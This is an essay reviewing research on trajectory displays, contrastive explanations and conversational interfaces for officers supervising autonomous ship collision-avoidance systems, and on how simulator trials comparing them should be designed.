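# Comparing types of explanation in simulator trials of supervised autonomous systems

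## Supervising an autonomous ship

An autonomous ship has software that can navigate it for at least part of a voyage without anyone steering. People will supervise such ships for the foreseeable future. The supervisor monitors the system, accepts or declines the manoeuvres it proposes, and takes over when necessary. Designers can help by displaying what the system plans to do, explaining why it proposes one manoeuvre rather than another, or letting the supervisor ask it questions. Researchers can test which of these makes people better supervisors by running trials with professional navigators in ship simulators, which avoids experimenting on real traffic.

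### One encounter

*Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example of a radar picture. Own ship, the vessel under supervision, meets another motor vessel head-on. The display marks the other ship in red because the two are on course to pass closer than the system's minimum distance. The system proposes a turn of 12 degrees to starboard (right) and draws the resulting track for the next three six-minute steps. An officer supervising the ship would have to approve the turn or take control before the decision point, when the system would begin the manoeuvre.

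The officer may be on the bridge or ashore in a remote operations centre, a control room from which people monitor and can control ships.

The software behind the proposal is a collision avoidance system. Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, treat its task as a search for the cheapest path. The planner they use starts from the course and speed that the autopilot would otherwise follow, and generates candidate trajectories by adding fixed offsets: some degrees to starboard, say, or a reduction in speed. For each candidate it simulates own ship's motion, predicts where the other ships will be, and adds up a set of costs. Some costs rise with the risk of collision and with breaches of the traffic rules. Others rise with departures from the planned course and speed, or with changes from what the ship was doing a moment earlier. The candidate with the lowest total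 becomes the proposal. For a situation $S$, a set $\mathcal{T}$ of candidate trajectories and a set $F$ of costs, the chosen trajectory is

$$\tau^* = \operatorname*{argmin}_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}} \sum_{f \in F} f(S,\tau)$$

and the planner repeats the calculation every five seconds. The 12-degree turn is "best" only in the sense that it had the lowest sum. An officer who dislikes it may object to the weight of one of the costs, to the prediction of what the other ship will do, or to the fact that the manoeuvre he or she would have chosen was never among the candidates.

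The traffic rules are the COLREGs, the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea. In a crossing or overtaking encounter, one ship must give way and the other must stand on, which means keeping its course and speed. When two power-driven ships meet head-on, neither stands on, and both turn to starboard so that they pass port side to port side. The system's proposed turn is therefore in the right direction, but its size is more debatable. Under the same rules, a change of course should, if circumstances allow, be large enough for another ship to notice readily by eye or on radar, and an officer could reasonably think 12 degrees is too small.

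Officers judge such a turn largely by the closest point of approach, the smallest distance two ships will reach if both follow their predicted paths. Suppose two ships approach head-on at 12 knots each, starting six nautical miles apart, and only own ship can turn. If it doesn't, the closest point of approach is zero and the ships meet in 15 minutes. An immediate 12-degree turn raises it to about 0.6 nautical miles (ignoring the time the ship takes to swing round). If the officer deliberates for seven and a half minutes before approving the same turn, the ships are only three nautical miles apart and the closest point of approach is about 0.3 nautical miles. A proposal that was adequate when the system made it can therefore be inadequate by the time the officer approves it, and time spent reading an explanation reduces the margin.

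Jose and colleagues deal with this by explaining manoeuvres in advance. Their software simulates the future movements of own ship and the surrounding traffic in five-second steps until the planner first departs from the autopilot's course or speed. It then shows that manoeuvre to the supervisor, who can study it before the decision point.

### Why the job is hard

An officer on a conventional watch usually comes to a head-on encounter already aware of the surrounding traffic, because keeping track of it is most of the work. A supervisor may have had nothing to do for hours. People who monitor reliable automation tend to become less attentive, expect the system to cope, and take in less of what the instruments show because they are not handling the ship. Human-factors researchers call this being out of the loop. When the alert comes, the supervisor has minutes to work out what the traffic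 is doing, and in a control room ashore must do so without the motion of the ship or a direct view from the bridge windows.

The supervisor also has to understand a plan they did not make. When van de Merwe and colleagues tried out their display designs on two licensed navigators, they asked the navigators to talk through how the system would solve each conflict, not how they would solve it themselves, which is what navigators spend their careers doing. A supervisor may see a good manoeuvre at once, find that the system proposes a different one, and then have to work out whether the difference matters.

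A human master still has overall responsibility for an autonomous cargo ship, even when ashore, under a code from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. The code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not mandatory. A mandatory version should enter into force on 1 January 2032, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026).

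What the supervisor has to regain in those few minutes is situation awareness. The definition that the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a committee of the American scientific academies, takes from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley has three levels:

- Level 1 is perceiving what is present. In the encounter above, that means a motor vessel ahead, with its range, course and speed.
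- Level 2 is understanding what it means: the ships are meeting head-on, they will pass too close, and both ought to turn.
- Level 3 is projecting what will happen next, for example that a turn to starboard clears the first ship but takes own ship closer to another.

A supervisor needs this awareness of both the traffic and the system. The software may fail at level 1 by missing a small boat, at level 2 by classifying a head-on encounter as a crossing, or at level 3 by predicting a straight path for a ferry that is about to turn into port. Each of these errors can still produce a plausible track on the screen. To catch the error, the officer has to notice that the system's picture of the situation differs from his or her own, which requires some access to the system's picture.

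### Transparency and explainability

Jose and colleagues take their terms from Endsley's 2023 paper *Supporting Human-AI Teams*. Transparency means sharing what the system perceives and is doing, while explainability means making clear the objectives and decision-making behind those actions. The red mark on the other ship and the track drawn across the radar picture are examples of transparency. An example of explainability is a line of text with the system's reason for ruling out the original course, which was that the closest point of approach would have been zero.

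Other authors define transparency more broadly. Van de Merwe and colleagues include the system's reasons, along with what it is doing now and what it will do next. The National Academies divide transparency into explainability and "display transparency". The narrower definition is more convenient for a comparative trial because an experimenter can then vary the reasons while holding the picture of the traffic constant.

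The differences in vocabulary reflect a disagreement about when it is useful to give reasons. In her talk *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, Endsley argues that displays of the present and the near future best support situation awareness. She describes explainable AI as mainly retrospective and says it builds the user's mental model, the general understanding of how the system works that a person brings to the next encounter. The National Academies committee similarly expects people in fast-moving situations to decide mainly from real-time displays, because they cannot absorb extensive explanations when their workload is high. It allows for explanations of a recommended action before the decision when there is time to take them in.

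A ship encounter falls between these cases. Fifteen minutes is a long time compared with what a fighter cockpit or a car allows, so an officer with a single ship ahead has time to read two lines of text, but hardly needs them. Explanations should be more useful when several ships are converging and every manoeuvre that solves one problem makes another worse, but those encounters leave the least attention for reading. Argument alone won't settle which effect is larger. If Endsley is right about mental models, an explanation might also do little for the decision at hand and still improve the supervisor's judgement three encounters later, and a trial that looked at each encounter in isolation would miss that.

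The evidence for transparency is fairly encouraging. The National Academies committee cites a review of 15 studies in which Wickens and colleagues found significant support for the idea that transparency counteracts the effects of being out of the loop. In the maritime case, van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, includes a controlled experiment with 34 navigators in which transparency affected situation awareness and task performance but not mental workload. These findings do not show how much a supervisor gains from being given reasons in addition to a good display. Under the code printed in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), software should be transparent and explainable, and operators should be able to take over in time to limit the risk, but the clause on explainability does not specify a kind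 of explanation.

### What it would mean to validate an explanation

Jose and colleagues studied contrastive explanations, which answer "why this manoeuvre rather than that one?". Four experienced officers tried them in an exploratory study and mostly rated them well. As a stricter test, Jose and colleagues recommend comparing contrastive explanations with other types in scenario-based trials, held in high-fidelity nautical simulators (which closely reproduce a ship's bridge) or in remote operations centres.

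Validating an explanation for safety means showing that supervisors act better with it. In the encounter above, acting better means approving the turn if it is sound, declining it if it is not, and doing either early enough to affect the outcome. Whether officers like the explanation is a separate question. Jose and colleagues warn that their participants' favourable ratings may partly reflect novelty. They also leave open whether the explanations made officers better at deciding when to accept a proposal, which was one of their research questions.

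Officers may rate an explanation highly even when it makes a bad decision more likely. According to the National Academies committee, explanations tend to raise people's trust in automation and bring a risk of over-reliance, even when they contain no meaningful new information. Suppose the collision avoidance system proposes a turn to starboard to avoid a ship ahead, but has failed to detect a fishing boat off the starboard bow, which makes the turn dangerous. The attached explanation, that turning raises the closest point of approach from zero to 0.6 miles, is true of the ship ahead but does not apply to the boat. An officer who finds the explanation clear and sensible may be more inclined to approve the turn than one who saw only the track and kept checking the radar. The officer who approved the turn might well still rate the explanation highly afterwards.

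For this reason, a trial has to count good refusals as well as good acceptances. The National Academies committee describes a 2016 experiment by Mercado and colleagues that counted both when participants received recommendations from a software agent. When the experimenters added the agent's reasoning to a basic display, correct use of the agent rose by 11% and correct rejection by 12%. When they also added information about uncertainty, correct use rose by only a further 2%, while correct rejection rose by 14%. If they had measured only how often people followed good advice, they would have concluded that the uncertainty information was nearly worthless. The figures come from a different task, so there is no reason to expect the same ones on a ship's bridge, but a maritime trial could mislead in the same way if it included only good manoeuvres.

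The call is also for a comparison between types of explanation, which is more demanding than a comparison with nothing. Outperforming a blank screen would prove little, because no one would ask an officer to supervise with one. The realistic minimum is a trajectory display, which charts the planned path and the predicted movements of other ships without giving reasons. If officers decide just as well with that alone, the added text takes time to read without improving their decisions. Conversational explanation, at the other end of the range, lets the supervisor ask the system questions and get answers in dialogue. It could address an officer's specific doubt about a particular turn, but the officer has to think of the right question while the ships are still approaching each other.

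## Trajectory displays, contrastive explanations and conversational explanations

All three explanation types can run on the same planner, but they provide different information. A trajectory display shows what the ships will do, a contrastive explanation gives the reason the planner chose that plan over an alternative, and a conversational explanation answers whatever the supervisor asks, as long as the software can interpret the question and work out the answer. Giving supervisors more freedom to ask questions requires more software components, and each added component can introduce errors.

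### The trajectory display

A trajectory display draws paths that the planner has already calculated, so the harder decision for a designer is how much else to show. Van de Merwe and colleagues expected that showing everything at once would overload the supervisor, while showing a single item would hide too much of how the system reached its decision, so they built their display up in layers.

Van de Merwe and colleagues based the order of the layers on a simple model of information processing, in which a system acquires information, analyses it, selects a decision and carries it out. They start with the decision because a supervisor first needs to know whether the system can avoid the collision, and only then has a reason to look further. The other layers work backwards from the decision.

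The first explanation shows the planned path. In the head-on encounter described earlier, the officer sees the track of the 12-degree turn, the letters "GW", which mean that own ship intends to give way, and a panel with the current and next course and speed.

The next layer adds the traffic that affects the plan. Besides the red mark on the ship ahead, an orange mark shows a ship that the planner has to take into account during the manoeuvre. Short labels give the type of encounter and vessel. A marking around own ship shows where it can manoeuvre within one six-minute step, and tables beside the radar picture list details of the other ships and the factors behind the system's choice of safe speed. This comes close to giving reasons, but the officer still has to work out why the traffic calls for this particular turn.

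The last layer shows everything the system has perceived. Each target gets a green circle and an initial classification, and the tables now include sensor status. Most of this is clutter in an ordinary encounter, but only this layer would help with the undetected fishing boat in the earlier example. An officer who sees a boat on the radar with no green circle around it knows that the planner has left it out.

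A display of predicted movements has to show time as well as place. In Jose and colleagues' interface, each ship's future path is a row of dots whose spacing depends on the ship's speed. If own ship is travelling at 12 knots and its track crosses a ferry's predicted track two nautical miles ahead, it will reach the crossing point in ten minutes. If the ferry takes sixteen minutes to get there, own ship will by then be 1.2 nautical miles past the point, and the crossing tracks pose no danger. An officer who saw only the lines might object to a good plan.

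In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025) tested layers of labels, diagrams and simulations on nautical students and licensed navigators in a simulator. Participants preferred the layers that helped them project what would happen next. But the layers did not improve situation awareness at every level, and participants tended towards passive decisions. Trials therefore shouldn't treat a trajectory display as a neutral baseline, since it may already make people more inclined to let the plan run.

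### Fact and foil

Contrastive explanations give the planner's reasons for rejecting the alternatives, which the display leaves the officer to guess. They rest on a finding from the social sciences that people who ask why something happened usually have another outcome in mind. An officer who asks "why turn to starboard?" may mean "rather than holding course", "rather than turning to port" or "rather than slowing down", and each needs a different answer. The manoeuvre the system chose is called the fact, and the alternative is called the foil.

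Specifying a foil makes the answer shorter because it only has to cover the differences between the 12-degree turn and the foil. A full account of the turn would have to cover every cost in the planner's sum and every predicted movement behind those costs. Jose and colleagues can compute the differences easily because each of the seven costs corresponds to something a navigator would recognise.

Their software compares the fact with two foils. One is the original route, at the course and speed the autopilot would have kept. The other is an alternative with some chosen feature: a port turn, a starboard turn, a lower speed, or a course closer to or farther from the original route. They settled on these features after discussions with a certified marine officer, because navigators describe manoeuvres in such terms. The software keeps only the candidates that have the feature, a set written $\mathcal{T}^{\text{alt}}$,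 and picks the cheapest of them:

$$\tau^{\text{alt}} = \operatorname*{argmin}_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}^{\text{alt}}} \sum_{f \in F} f(S,\tau)$$

It then looks for the reason. Let $\tau'$ be either foil, and let $F_{\text{exp}}$ be the set of costs on which the fact $\tau^*$ scores lower than $\tau'$. The explanation uses the cost with the largest reduction:

$$f_{\text{exp}} = \operatorname*{argmax}_{f \in F_{\text{exp}}} \left[ f(S,\tau') - f(S,\tau^*) \right]$$

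The following numbers are invented, and use only three of the seven costs, but they show how the method works in the head-on encounter.

| Trajectory | Collision risk | COLREGs | Course deviation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact: 12 degrees to starboard | 2 | 0 | 12 | 14 |
| Foil: original route | 60 | 10 | 0 | 70 |
| Foil: port turn | 3 | 40 | 8 | 51 |

The starboard turn has two explanations because it is compared with two foils, the original route and the port turn. Compared with the original route, it reduces collision risk by 58 and the COLREGs cost by 10, and increases course deviation by 12. The largest reduction is in collision risk, so that is the reason given. Compared with the port turn, it reduces collision risk by only 1 and the COLREGs cost by 40, so the reason given is the traffic rules.

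A navigator cannot act on a cost of 58, so the last step converts the cost into a measure. Collision risk becomes the distance at the closest point of approach, the COLREGs cost becomes the number of the relevant rule, and deviations from the autopilot's references become the change in course or speed. The software puts the measure into a prepared sentence. In this example, the navigator might read that the original route passes the other ship at 0 miles and the proposed turn at 0.6 miles, and that a turn to port would breach Rule 14, which covers head-on encounters.

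The table shows the best port turn the planner could find, which may not be the one the officer had in mind. An officer thinking of a bold 30-degree turn to port would get an answer about a smaller one. In this case the answer would probably be the same for both turns, but it might differ if there were a shallow patch or a third ship nearby.

### What the comparison leaves out

The text always favours the proposal. Because the fact has the lowest total, it must beat any foil with a higher total on at least one cost, so the software can always complete the sentence. The definition excludes every cost on which the fact does worse. In the example, the officer does not learn that the starboard turn takes the ship farther off course than either alternative, or how close the decision was. If the port turn had a COLREGs cost of 5 instead of 40, its total would be 16 against 14 for the starboard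 turn, nearly a tie, and the sentence about Rule 14 would be the same.

A contrastive explanation omits whatever the fact and the foil have in common. Suppose another ship makes all the options dangerous, adding 50 to the collision risk of each. The totals rise to 64, 120 and 101, but the differences between them stay the same, so the comparison with the port turn still produces only a sentence about the traffic rules. An officer who ought to be slowing down or calling the other ship on the radio would see only a valid reason for preferring one dangerous manoeuvre to another.

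Any error in the costs also carries over into the explanation. If the ship ahead is really a slow vessel going the same way, and the software has its heading wrong, then own ship is overtaking and may pass on either side under the rules. The port turn's COLREGs cost should have been 0, which would have brought its total to 11 and made it the better choice. The explanation may help here, because an officer who reads "Rule 14" while looking at the stern of the ship ahead has a clear sign that something is wrong.

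An undetected fishing boat gives no such sign. If the software had detected it, the collision risk of the starboard turn might have been 80 instead of 2, raising the turn's total cost to 92 and making it the worst of the three options. Because the software missed the boat, no option's cost changes, and the officer reads the same two reassuring sentences, neither of which prompts a look at the radar.

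Jose and colleagues assume that the foil is one of the planner's own candidates, which guarantees that the planner rates the fact at least as highly. An officer may have in mind an alternative outside that set, such as "hold on for three minutes, then turn", and it might even be better than the proposal.

*Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning*, by Brandão, Canal and colleagues, describes software that handles such foils by letting the user specify an expected path with a few waypoints. The software first checks whether the path is feasible. If it is not, for example because the robot would hit something, the software finds a similar path that is feasible and asks whether the user meant that one. It then compares the user's path with the planner's on the measure the planner was minimising. If the user's path is no worse, the explanation is that the planner would have needed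 to start its search from a different point to find it. In another example, a planner with a ten-second time limit routed a robot's movement around one side of a table. When asked why it did not use the other side, the software searched for longer, found that route after about 30 seconds, and explained that the first search had stopped too early.

Answers like these can show that the user was right, which the method for ships cannot do, but they take time. Brandão and colleagues think that setting waypoints by hand would be unsuitable for fast-paced missions, and another 20 seconds of searching is a significant delay when ships are approaching each other. In their online questionnaire, 29 experienced roboticists gave each type of explanation a median satisfaction rating of 6 out of 7, but they did not have to make decisions using the explanations.

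### The study with four officers

Jose and colleagues tried their explanations on four mariners who held, or had held, deck officer certificates at management level, the level required of masters and chief mates. Each session lasted 30 to 45 minutes. The researchers introduced the officers to explainability and contrastive explanations, asked them to imagine supervising a collision avoidance system, and showed them a picture of the interface. The officers then watched four videos of simulated traffic on a ferry route in calm conditions and decided for each whether to accept the proposed manoeuvre.

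The interface drew the proposed track in white, the alternative in orange and the original route in faint red. A table beside the map gave the course and speed for each, with the two explanations in tinted boxes underneath and details of the other vessels below. Two videos showed a single other vessel, which met own ship head-on in one and crossed its path in the other. The other two videos were more complicated. In one, own ship met two vessels head-on, and in the other it had to give way to one crossing vessel and stand on for another.

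These were easy conditions for the software. The other vessels moved in straight lines and never took avoiding action, there was no risk of running aground, and the system had exact positions for every vessel. Own ship was an eight-metre boat that could turn quickly and reach 34 knots. One officer said that the choice of manoeuvre matters more on a large ship that responds slowly, so explanations might be more useful there.

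The conditions were also easy for the officers, who could pause and rewind the videos, although the researchers reminded them that the situation was time-critical. They wrote their decisions on paper. All of them had the contrastive explanations in every trial, so nobody worked with the trajectory display alone.

The four officers accepted 12 of the 16 proposals. All four accepted in Trials 1 and 2, and three accepted in Trial 4. In Trial 3, which had two head-on encounters, three declined. They wanted to communicate with the other vessels and choose a different manoeuvre, which broke a COLREGs rule. Trial designers have to decide in advance whether to score such a refusal as an error. The officer who accepted in Trial 3 said that seeing the alternatives had helped.

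After the trials, the officers answered six questions on a scale from 0 to 10, with 5 as neutral:

- how useful the explanations were for supervising the system
- how useful they were for understanding its reasoning
- how useful it was to have an alternative manoeuvre as well as the original route
- whether the information was sufficient for their decision
- how the explanations affected their ability to react quickly
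- their overall preference

The officers gave favourable ratings for usefulness, understanding, the alternative manoeuvre and overall preference, but they were less sure that they had enough information to decide. Jose and colleagues suggest that this may be because the interface lacked things a navigator normally has, such as an electronic chart, radar plotting tools or a live camera.

The findings on workload are mixed and rather limited. Jose and colleagues conclude from the question about reacting quickly that the explanations added to workload, but they did not measure workload separately. One officer paid little attention to the explanations in the first scenario because "I could look at the trajectory to understand". Another thought they could be useful with several ships and could even shorten reaction times. The suggestion that explanations help in complex encounters but are a burden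 in simple ones is plausible, but it rests largely on comments like these. The pause button also removed the time pressure that makes reading hard in a complex encounter.

The study could not show that contrastive explanations improve decisions, and Jose and colleagues did not set out to evaluate the officers' performance. It had no comparison condition, so the 12 acceptances out of 16 don't show whether the explanations made officers more willing to accept, less willing, or neither. The trials also included no deliberately faulty proposals, so the high acceptance rate could reflect good judgement, excessive trust, or both. Even with a comparison condition, four participants would have been too few for a reliable result.

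The study is more useful as a source of design advice. One officer considered alternatives with reduced speed unnecessary, because navigators rarely slow down to avoid a collision. Others asked for alternatives with different passing distances and times to the closest point of approach. The officers disagreed about when explanations should appear, so Jose and colleagues suggested providing them on request. Three of the four officers wanted to choose the alternative themselves, but in the study the researchers had picked it for each scenario.

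### Asking the system questions

An officer who selects "port turn" from a menu of alternatives is already asking the system a question. A conversational interface lets officers phrase the question in their own words and ask about things that aren't on the menu.

When an officer asks "why not go round to port?", the software first identifies the type of question (a request for a reason) and its subject (a port turn). It then sends the planner a tool call (a request for another program to calculate something) for the lowest-cost port turn and its costs. The planner returns the numbers, and the software converts them into a sentence about the rule for head-on encounters. If the officer then asks "what about 20 degrees to starboard?", the process repeats with a new calculation.

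The answer to the first question is the same contrastive explanation as before. A conversation can therefore contain contrastive explanations, but the supervisor chooses the foil and when to ask. It can also cover questions that are not contrastive. Asking "Have you detected the boat on our starboard bow?" would expose the most dangerous error in the earlier example, but only an officer who had already noticed the boat would ask. The green circles on a trajectory display would show the answer without anyone having to ask.

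Conversational interfaces for autonomous vehicles predate current language models. *Explainable Autonomy* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018) describes MIRIAM, a chat window that ran beside the map display for autonomous underwater vehicles. MIRIAM was a scripted agent that used hand-written rules to interpret what the operator typed, including follow-ups such as "what about vehicle1?" after a question about another vehicle's battery. Its explanations came from an expert who watched videos of missions and explained the vehicle's behaviour aloud. The researchers turned this commentary into a decision tree. When an operator asked why the vehicle was spiralling upwards, the software checked the tree against the current state of the mission, found the possible reasons, and gave each a confidence level of high (above 80%), medium (40% to 80%) or low (below 40%).

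The replies came from fixed templates. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues chose these because their customers, such as the military and energy companies, preferred to avoid the variability of statistical text generation. The method relies only on an expert's account of the behaviour, so it works with any kind of control software but may give a plausible reason that was not the actual cause. Jose and colleagues' method avoids this weakness because it uses the costs that determined the manoeuvre.

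Chiyah Garcia and colleagues compared three styles of explanation with 21 people who worked on software for underwater vehicles, including operators and engineers. Seven saw several possible reasons in detail, seven saw only the most likely reason in detail, and seven saw several reasons in brief. Those who saw the brief list rated their understanding highest, with a mean of 5.9 out of 7, against 5.3 for the detailed list and 5.0 for the single reason. In one scenario the most likely reason changed as more data arrived, so people who had seen only one reason got a different answer when the question came up again. Contrastive explanations could cause the same problem, because they also give a single reason, which a planner may revise every few seconds. But the participants only watched videos in which someone else asked the questions, so the experiment did not show how well people use conversation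 to get explanations.

A language model can process almost any wording, but without a connection to the planner it has no reliable information to give. Hodne and Skåden (2022), in *Automation Transparency For Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships Through Conversational User Interfaces*, built an early conversational interface with GPT-3, a primitive language model by current standards. It was meant for people on other ships and in vessel traffic services ashore, who would otherwise get no answer when they called an autonomous ship by radio. GPT-3 composed replies using a written description of the ship's surroundings and guidelines for maritime radio communication.

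They chose a low "temperature", which makes the model's wording less random, because a ship's answers ought to be reliable. They also set a penalty that pushed the model towards new material, reasoning that someone who repeated a question had not found the first answer sufficient. This could be a bad choice for a supervising officer, who may repeat a question to check whether the plan has changed and could take a differently worded answer to mean that it has.

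Seven ship officers and two traffic service operators tried the prototype in a web browser. The officers' task was based on the fatal 2021 collision between the *Scot Carrier* and the *Karin Høj*. Each officer was aboard the slower ship and had to find out through conversation what the autonomous ship heading towards them intended to do. Hodne and Skåden report that participants felt they gained situation awareness from the exchange, though the answers came from a text the researchers had prepared.

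Hodne, Skåden and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational user interfaces for maritime autonomous surface ships*, then tested a working prototype in a ship simulator. The system gave coherent answers, but participants trusted it less than they trusted a human ship officer. One cause was that the interface was not connected to an autonomy system, so it gave inaccurate answers. Its speech also lacked human intonation, and participants felt that it could not collaborate. A newer language model would fix the voice, but it would still need a connection to the autonomy system to report the ship's planned course reliably.

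### Where wrong answers enter

Connecting the language model to a planner removes the most obvious source of error but leaves several others. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, built a full pipeline of this kind for a planning task on land. Participants had to fit a family's activities into one afternoon. Each activity had a score, and there was too little time for all of them. One language-model component classified each question and identified its topic. A conventional program computed which activities were incompatible, and another language-model component put the result into words.

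The study compared the language-model interface with a scripted one that used the same program but offered a fixed set of questions and template answers. The 66 lay participants who used the language model scored an average of 20.8 out of 27, and the 65 who used the templates scored 20.5, which was not a significant difference. The language-model group asked about half as many questions and found the explanations significantly more helpful. On this evidence, free wording makes an explanation more pleasant to use without necessarily improving the plan that people end up with. Deck officers supervising a ship might benefit more or less from free wording than lay people planning an afternoon, because they know better what to ask but have less time.

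In a pilot study, lay users often struggled to formulate questions, so Fouilhé and colleagues added a component that suggested some. In the main study, 61.7% of the language-model group's questions were suggestions that people had clicked on. Adding such suggestions to a ship's interface would make it faster to use, but would also bring back something like the menu, and the suggestions may draw attention away from the question that matters.

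Fouilhé and colleagues checked 100 questions by hand and found that the software had interpreted 91 correctly. Most of the errors were in routing. The software either asked for clarification it did not need or treated a new question as a follow-up and answered from the earlier exchange instead of making a fresh calculation. A user planning an afternoon usually has to ask one more question as a result. On a ship, the traffic has moved since the earlier exchange, so an officer who asks "is there still room to turn to port?" and gets an answer based on the situation two minutes ago may act on a gap that has closed.

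A scripted agent is less exposed to this. It can report when a question doesn't match its rules, and it has a limited number of templates, so a designer can test each one before anyone goes to sea. Its weakness is that it can't answer reasonable questions that nobody foresaw. A language model will usually answer such questions, even when no tool can calculate the answer, and its answers may look no different from calculated ones.

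The calculation can be wrong in all the ways that affect contrastive explanations, and the final wording can add another error. Suppose the planner returns a passing distance of 0.6 miles, and the language model writes that own ship "will pass safely". The language model has added a judgement about safety that is the officer's job to make. Fouilhé and colleagues did not measure how often their final answers misstated the results behind them, because they considered the correctness of a summarised explanation too difficult to assess within their study. Anyone who tests a conversational interface on a ship's bridge will need to record every question, tool call and answer to be able to tell whether an officer decided poorly or was given bad information.

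## Making the explanation conditions comparable

Suppose a trial gives twenty officers a trajectory display with contrastive text beside it, and gives another twenty the same display with a chat window. The chat group declines more of the faulty proposals. This result would not be enough to conclude that conversation makes people better supervisors, because the groups differed in other ways too. The chat group may have learned facts that the text left out, read more words, or received the explanation later. They may also have looked harder at the radar because they had to think of a question. What a designer should build depends on which of these differences caused the result.

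### Five differences between a text panel and a chat window

The most serious difference is in the information each condition provides. The text panel described earlier gives one reason per foil, while a chat window connected to the planner can also list the vessels the system has detected. In the encounter with the undetected fishing boat, an officer who asks about the boat learns that the planner has missed it and declines the turn. The result favours conversation, although a line of text listing the detected vessels might have worked just as well and cost far less to build.

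In *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, a study of people diagnosing spacecraft faults with an AI agent, more advanced explanations were particularly effective when the diagnosis was uncertain. This suggests that an explanation's content alone can change a trial's result. If the same holds at sea, an interface with more advanced content would have an advantage in difficult encounters, whatever form its explanations took.

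The length of an explanation matters because reading takes time. At 200 words a minute, a 25-word template sentence takes about eight seconds to read, and a 120-word reply from a language model takes 36. If the chat group decides too late, wordy answers may be the cause, and a designer can fix that by instructing the model to be brief.

Explanations may also differ in whether they are written or spoken. An officer has to look away from the radar to read an answer. A spoken answer leaves the eyes free, but it competes with the radio and is hard to skim. A trial that compares contrastive text with a talking assistant therefore also compares reading with listening.

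Timing usually favours the panel, which can appear with the proposal. If typing a question takes 15 seconds, calculating the answer 5 and reading it 7, three exchanges take 81 seconds. Two ships closing at a combined 24 knots come about half a nautical mile nearer in that time. Luebbers (2024), in *Spatially-Grounded Communication for Mental Model Alignment in Human-Robot Teams*, studies the timing and the content of a robot's justifications as separate problems.

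Finally, the panel shows its text to everyone, while the chat window helps only officers who ask questions. Those most inclined to approve a proposal with little scrutiny are probably the least likely to ask. But asking could itself help, because putting a doubt into words may lead an officer to check the radar again. In that case, a simple prompt such as "What would you do here?" might produce much of the benefit without a language model.

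If the chat window's extra content improves decisions but its delays make them worse, the two effects can cancel out, and the trial may find no difference between two interfaces that work very differently.

### Contrast or brevity?

Differences in length are a problem in the published evidence on contrastive explanations. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, compared no explanation, a full explanation and a contrastive one. BDI agents are programs that choose their actions using explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. A full explanation lists all the beliefs, goals and preferences that led to an action. A contrastive explanation keeps only those that help to explain why the agent chose that action over a specified alternative, called the foil. In one example, an agent going for coffee fetches its own staff card. The full explanation has six elements, while the answer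 to "why your own card rather than a colleague's?" has two.

Winikoff first measured how much shorter contrastive explanations were than full ones on 1,000 randomly generated agents. Once full explanations had more than about ten elements, the median size of the contrastive explanations stayed roughly constant as the full explanations got longer.

He then surveyed adults from the general public online and received 161 responses. After he removed those from inattentive or inconsistent participants, 104 remained. Each participant read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone. All three groups read a description of the situation and what the system did, and two also read an explanation.

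Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones. On a five-point scale, the medians were 3.5 against 3.0 for the pancake robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. The other results were weaker:

- Participants who read contrastive explanations were more confident that the system had acted correctly in two of the six scenarios, and felt they understood it better in one. With six separate tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about one in four if the tests are independent, so a single significant scenario means little.
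- The two groups did not differ in how they rated the quality of the explanations or their level of detail.
- When all the participants compared the two versions directly, they preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no significant preference in the remaining two.

Explanations had no clear benefit. Neither type produced significantly more trust than no explanation, and in two scenarios people who read full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read none.

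Length could account for much of the advantage of contrastive explanations over full ones. When the pancake robot takes ingredients from the cupboard, the full explanation has 36 words and the contrastive one has 10. Across the six scenarios, the full versions run from 22 to 53 words and the contrastive versions from 8 to 30. In four of the six, the contrastive text does not name the foil. For example, the robot mixes by hand "because I do not have a mixer", so the reader sees a shorter list of reasons with no visible comparison. Both scenarios in which contrastive explanations increased confidence are among these four. Participants may have liked the contrastive versions because they left out obvious goals, such as wanting to make pancakes. Winikoff also suspects that explanations that are too long or complex reduce trust.

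To separate contrast from brevity, an experiment needs short explanations that are not contrastive and long ones that are. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, varied both. Their participants used a decision tree describing a software agent's behaviour to predict how it would move through a maze. A complete tree gave the agent's move in every situation. A contrastive tree gave the move only where it differed from a simple rule that participants had memorised, and otherwise indicated that the agent followed the rule. Small trees had four or five end points and large ones had nine or ten.

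Complete trees generally worked better than contrastive trees when they were the same size or smaller, and no worse when they were larger. Contrast itself therefore gave no advantage in this task, perhaps because participants had to keep recalling the rule. Deck officers should find the recall easier because they already know the COLREGs and often have an alternative manoeuvre in mind. The trees also described everything the agent would do, whereas a supervisor needs an explanation of one manoeuvre. Even so, the result is a good reason not to attribute a benefit to contrast when it may be due to brevity.

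A ship trial can control for length by adding a group whose text is as long as the contrastive explanation but gives no reasons. The text might read, "The system proposes to alter course 12 degrees to starboard, pass the vessel ahead, and then return to the planned route." If officers decide as well with this text as with the contrastive explanation, the reasons did not improve their decisions. This control is particularly useful when measuring trust, because explanations can raise trust even when they contain nothing new.

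Winikoff found no clear benefit from explanation, but *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) found that explainability correlated with both trust and performance. It tested several forms of explanation with the same procedure, in which participants read a scenario, received an explanation from a virtual agent and chose one of four answers. However, participants saw the correct answer and their running score after every question, so those who were doing well may have judged the agent more generously.

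### What the baseline should be

On a ship, a contrastive explanation normally appears beside a trajectory display. The baseline should therefore be the same display without the explanation, so that the trial measures what the explanation adds.

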